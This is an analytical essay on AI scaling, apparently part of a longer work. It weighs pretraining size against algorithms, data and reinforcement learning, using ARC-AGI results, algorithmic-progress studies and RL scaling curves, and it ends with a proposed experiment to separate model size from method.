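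This is the clearest case of a score that barely rose through years of larger pretraining runs, then rose sharply after a change of method. But OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public practice puzzles, so the rise doesn't measure general ability alone. A much larger pretrained model might also have begun to succeed without reinforcement learning, as happened on WiC after a period of flat scores, but nobody has tested this.

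ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 version, replaces the grids with small games. An agent gets no instructions and must explore each game, infer its rules and goals, and plan its actions (Buntz 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that relies on OpenAI's own features. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model keeps, while the adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls and condenses long conversations. The run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the standard harness.

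The same network produced both results, so size and training don't explain the 37-point difference between them. Switching off Astra's extended reasoning made far less difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% inside the adapter with reasoning set to none, 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum reasoning. The adapter mainly stops the model from losing its earlier work and doesn't solve the puzzles itself, so one could argue that the standard harness understates what the network can do.

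Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW, which had printed that comparison itself, points out that Sol's figure comes from the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness, which is still a very large rise. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the rise to years of research and large-scale work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, rather than to size.

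### How much came from algorithms

Researchers have tried to divide progress between compute and everything else by estimating how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one. If a 2023 method reaches the same loss as a 2012 method with a hundredth of the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 100.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the gains from better algorithms statistically, using the published results of 230 models. They estimated a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, while training compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for a little under 40% of the progress and compute for the rest. Ho and colleagues attributed about a fifth of the algorithmic gain to the transformer, and judged that growing compute had probably contributed most to recent gains.

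In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold saving in compute, but at first could explain only a small part of it. They trained small transformers and changed one component at a time. Changes to activation functions, positional encodings, normalisation, learning-rate schedules and optimisers each saved less than half the compute. All the improvements together, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, cut compute by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate savings. Adding other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts layers, better data and better tokenisers brought the total to a factor of about 76.

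Most of the missing factor turned out to depend on scale. At a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and at a lower loss 29 times as much. The gap widens because the two curves have different slopes. Suppose the reducible part of the loss is a × C^(−p) for the old architecture and b × C^(−q) for the new one. Setting the two equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

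compute saved = K × C^(1 − p/q)

where C is the compute spent on the old architecture and K is a constant. If the slopes are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. With invented slopes of p = 0.08 and q = 0.10, it grows tenfold whenever compute grows 100,000-fold. An architecture that saves a factor of 5 in a university experiment at 10¹⁷ FLOP then saves a factor of 50 at 10²², though nobody has invented anything in between.

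Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their measured slopes to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of compute for notable models in 2023. At that scale, they credit the switch from LSTMs to early transformers with a factor of 352. Chinchilla's correction to the balance between model size and data contributes a factor of 3.7, and all the changes that help equally at every scale contribute a factor of about 2.6. The product is roughly 3,400, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

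The extrapolation is very long, since the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. A single-layer LSTM represented all earlier architectures. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs at scale, and a better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap. Hestness and colleagues had found that better architectures lower the curve without changing its slope, so the difference in slopes needs confirmation at larger sizes.

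If the result holds up, it supports the version of the scaling hypothesis that depends on companies having scaled one architecture. The transformer dates from 2017, before GPT-2, and removing the later components the team tested from a modern transformer hardly changed its slope. In terms of efficiency, companies therefore scaled something close to one architecture from 2019 to 2023. But the result also counts against the version that says the choice of network hardly matters, because an LSTM would have needed hundreds of times more compute to keep up.

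The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2. Both figures are correct, so a statement that algorithms contributed some percentage of progress has no definite meaning without a specified baseline and amount of compute.

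### Better text or better models

Much of what these studies call algorithmic progress may come from better training text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises this possibility and warns that relaxing some assumptions could change the published estimates by close to a factor of ten. Patel and Han (2026) tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined seven published model recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, with seven collections of text from 2019 to 2025, and trained the combinations from scratch with the same tokenizer and context length. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different texts are not comparable.

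Patel and Han found that, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text gave the same gain as using 12.0 times the compute, and the newest recipe the same gain as using 3.7 times. If the two gains were independent, together they would match a 44-fold increase in compute. But Patel and Han put the combined gain at 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. The gains therefore overlap, as they did for Gundlach's team, even though adding separate scores for recipe and text accounted for 88% of the variation in Patel and Han's grid.

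The ratio also depends on the benchmarks. The Pile, a varied dataset that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older web text, probably because the tests are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The Pile might have done better than the web text on a coding benchmark.

Patel and Han caution against concluding that work on models mattered little. They think its main value was to make large runs possible by keeping training stable and within memory limits, which a study of small models cannot measure. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones, which have more capacity to handle poorer text. Finally, they studied only pretraining, but they attribute many of the gains of the past two years to reinforcement learning.

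### How reinforcement learning scales

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how the pass rate grows with this training. They fitted

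R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the pass rate on held-out problems, and R₀ is its starting value. C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the compute at which half the total gain is reached, and B is the steepness of the curve. A is the ceiling on the pass rate, which more compute cannot raise. This S-curve was chosen over a power law because it gave more stable fits.

Companies often describe the same kind of data with a straight line against the logarithm of compute. An invented example shows why short runs aren't enough to distinguish that line from a curve with a ceiling. The curve has a starting rate of 20%, a ceiling of 60%, M = 10,000 GPU-hours and B = 1, and the straight line is drawn through its first three points.

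| GPU-hours | S-curve with a ceiling | Straight line in log compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 20,000 | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| 40,000 | 52.0% | 53.3% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 62.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% | 84.3% |

The curves differ by little more than a point at twice the fitted compute, and noise could easily hide that difference. At fifty times the fitted compute, one curve predicts that performance will have stalled, while the other predicts a very good model.

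Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a training run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and the rest of the run, up to 100,000 GPU-hours, stayed close to it. For a mixture-of-experts model, they extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. Both forecasts succeeded, but they extrapolated by factors of only 2 and about 3, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. They also predicted later stages of a run already under way, whereas a pretraining law predicts results for a larger model before its training begins. The held-out problems came from the same mathematics collection as the training set, so the curve provides little evidence about other abilities.

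A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so some flattening of its curve is inevitable and doesn't alone make reinforcement learning different from pretraining. The ceilings are more interesting because they can be well below 100% and differ between training recipes. Computing the last layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. If the fitted curves are right, the less precise version could not have reached 0.61 with any amount of compute. Some methods that led at small compute budgets also fell behind at larger ones, as some architectures do in pretraining.

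Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) later tested the curves beyond mathematics in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family for 200 steps, fitted both kinds of curve, and then continued training to step 350. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but less reliable for coding and planning. Even within one laboratory's experiments, which curve fit better depended on the training problems. A run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and code flattened as the S-curve predicts.

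Model size still matters. Discussing Khatri's work, the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls it the most influential thing to scale, because the mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. But those two models also differ in architecture and pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess so that they could control both pretraining and reinforcement learning. The loss after pretraining predicted well how strong a model would be after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more tokens improved faster. If the same is true of language, the gains a company gets from scaling reinforcement learning still depend partly on pretraining.

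Google DeepMind's results are more discouraging for a general law. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch on two video games. The average game score did not extrapolate well, but Elo ratings, which are borrowed from chess, did. To calculate them, they gave every pair of agents the same set of game levels and counted a win for whichever scored higher on each level. In one game, ten times the compute added about 241 points, which on the usual Elo scale means beating the weaker agent roughly 80% of the time. Ratings followed this trend over a hundredfold increase in compute, a much better test than a factor of two.

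But an agent can win most levels by a small margin, so we can't tell from a predictable rating how well it plays. In the other game, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute. The team links this to an effect in which progress on one part of a task holds back learning on the rest, and argues against expecting scaling laws for arbitrary environments.

### New abilities or reliable old ones

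A base model, meaning one with only pretraining, sometimes solves a hard problem if given enough attempts. With a success rate of one in 1,000, it has about a 64% chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts. Training that raises the rate to one in ten makes a seemingly incapable model useful, though it already had the skill. This resembles nostalgebraist's view that scale makes existing skills reliable.

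*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes the evidence for this reading. Models trained with reinforcement learning outperform their base models when each gets only a few attempts, but the base models often catch up when both get many. Changing the pretraining text also changes which behaviours reinforcement learning later strengthens.

Cheng and colleagues found this pattern most often in mathematics, where training raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved in 1,024 attempts. On a planning task that the base model almost always failed, training raised the single-attempt rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. They also found that the trained model's written reasoning used fewer strategies per question than the base model's, an average of 2.66 against 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy missing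 from the base model's 16 attempts. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that a strategy was new, and under the team's own theory, a model could solve more problems without any new strategy.

The dispute affects how much of the reasoning models' gains should be credited to pretraining scale. If reinforcement learning mostly selects among abilities learned in pretraining, then o3's jump on ARC-AGI came from abilities that larger pretraining runs had already put within reach, even though earlier models' scores stayed flat. If reinforcement learning builds new methods of reasoning, the new training produced the jump. The evidence so far favours selection for problems close to what a base model can do, but doesn't settle the question for harder problems.

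### Amodei, Sutskever and Sutton

Dario Amodei holds that nothing fundamental has changed. In his February 2026 conversation with Patel, he said that scores on mathematics contests rise linearly with the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic sees the same pattern on a wide variety of other tasks. He concluded that reinforcement learning is repeating the history of pretraining. Early language models were trained on narrow collections such as fan fiction and generalised poorly. Models began to generalise when they were trained on broad text from the web. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course as companies move from contest mathematics to code and then to many other tasks. He has also told the *Financial Times*, "We don't see anything slowing down," according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow" for AI scaling*.

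Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist and now head of Safe Superintelligence, disagrees about what to do next. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling because pretraining gave companies a low-risk way to turn money into better models. But text is finite, and he doubts that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. More fundamentally, he thinks models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He suspects that researchers design reinforcement-learning tasks to resemble the benchmarks so that models score well at release. He compares such a model to a student who wins at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice but has a worse career than a friend who did well after only 100 hours.

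The Decoder (2025) reports his later clarification that scaling will keep bringing improvements but that "something important" will still be missing. Astra's results a year later therefore don't refute him, though they would count against a prediction that progress would stop.

Richard Sutton's objection goes further. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, wrote "The Bitter Lesson", an essay that enthusiasts for scaling often cite because it argues that general methods that exploit computation beat built-in human knowledge. Patel gave Amodei a paraphrase of Sutton's objection, warning that it might not be exactly what Sutton thinks. According to the paraphrase, a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn a spreadsheet program. Companies do build such environments, which suggests that the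 core is absent and that they are scaling the wrong thing. Patel (2025) makes a similar point in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, noting that a supply chain of firms now builds environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel.

Amodei replies that the environments are not meant to cover every skill, just as pretraining is not meant to cover every sentence. He concedes that models need far more data than people do. He finds this puzzling but thinks it probably doesn't matter, because pretraining may correspond to part of evolution as well as to a lifetime's learning.

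The experiments don't yet show whether Amodei or Sutskever is right. According to Cheng and colleagues, the same mathematics training changed the performance of Qwen and Google's Gemma in opposite directions on many other tasks, which is weak evidence for general learning. But Amodei expects generalisation from broad training, and this training covered only mathematics, or mathematics and some code. Sutskever's worry about benchmarks is harder for outsiders to test because companies don't publish their training tasks. If he is right, a model can do better on every published test while becoming less general than its scores imply.

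### What the broad version still excludes

Nearly every change in the table fits one of the seven ingredients of Amodei's hypothesis. GPT-5's success with less training compute can count as a better use of a scalable objective, and better text is explicitly on the list. Khatri's finding that numerical precision raised a ceiling falls under numerical stability, even though it looks like a case of technique mattering more than compute.

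This broad hypothesis could still fail in several ways. Amodei told Patel that he is nearly certain about tasks whose results a program can check, but has a little doubt about others, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. He would be wrong, he said, if models mastered the checkable tasks but only partly generalised to the rest. That is a real risk for the hypothesis, though he gave no measure of partial generalisation. The hypothesis would also fail if a different learning algorithm matched the best models with a thousandth of their data and compute, which would vindicate Sutton. A third possible failure is a plateau despite growth in every ingredient, though supporters could then say that the data were not broad enough.

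None of these outcomes would test whether enlarging one architecture is sufficient, because that is not part of the hypothesis. Amodei also told Patel that he would not have predicted "the specific direction of code", so the broad version of the hypothesis does not include a prediction of which abilities come next.

### The experiment that would separate size from method

Someone would have to train one architecture on one mix of text at several sizes and leave everything else alone. With 20 tokens per parameter and the usual six operations per parameter per token, a suitable series might look like this:

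| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | Fit the forecasts |
| 3 billion | 60 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ | Fit the forecasts |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | Fit the forecasts |
| 30 billion | 600 billion | 1.1 × 10²³ | Test them |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Test them |

The whole series would take about 7% of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which several companies could afford. Every model would get the same instruction examples, small amount of reinforcement learning, prompts, harness, and limit on reasoning length. The researchers should tune the learning rate and batch size for each model size, since badly tuned small models misled Kaplan and colleagues. They should also repeat the smaller runs with different random seeds to measure how much scores vary by chance.

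An outside group would choose the tasks before training starts and publish forecasts that meet the criteria for a prediction. Some should be tasks that the three smallest models can already partly do. Others should be tasks that all three fail, and for these the group would forecast the model size at which success will begin. After training ends, the group would write more tasks to test generality.

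The rival arm would use the same compute differently. At the largest budget, for example, it would take the 30-billion-parameter model and use the remaining 90% of the compute for reinforcement learning, much as OpenAI seems to have favoured post-training with GPT-5. A second rival arm could replace the transformer with another architecture. Each rival arm has to run at three or more budgets, because an advantage at one scale may grow, shrink or reverse at the next.

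If the enlarged models passed the hard tasks near the forecast sizes and improved as much as the rivals, that would be the first strong support for the strict claim. If they improved as forecast but the rivals' lead grew, enlarging the network would be a reliable way to improve models but would not explain recent progress well. If the rivals learned tasks on which the largest plain model still scored at chance, enlarging would have failed for those tasks, at least up to 100 billion parameters. Patel and Han's grid is the closest published design, but its largest runs used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute in the last row and had no post-training.
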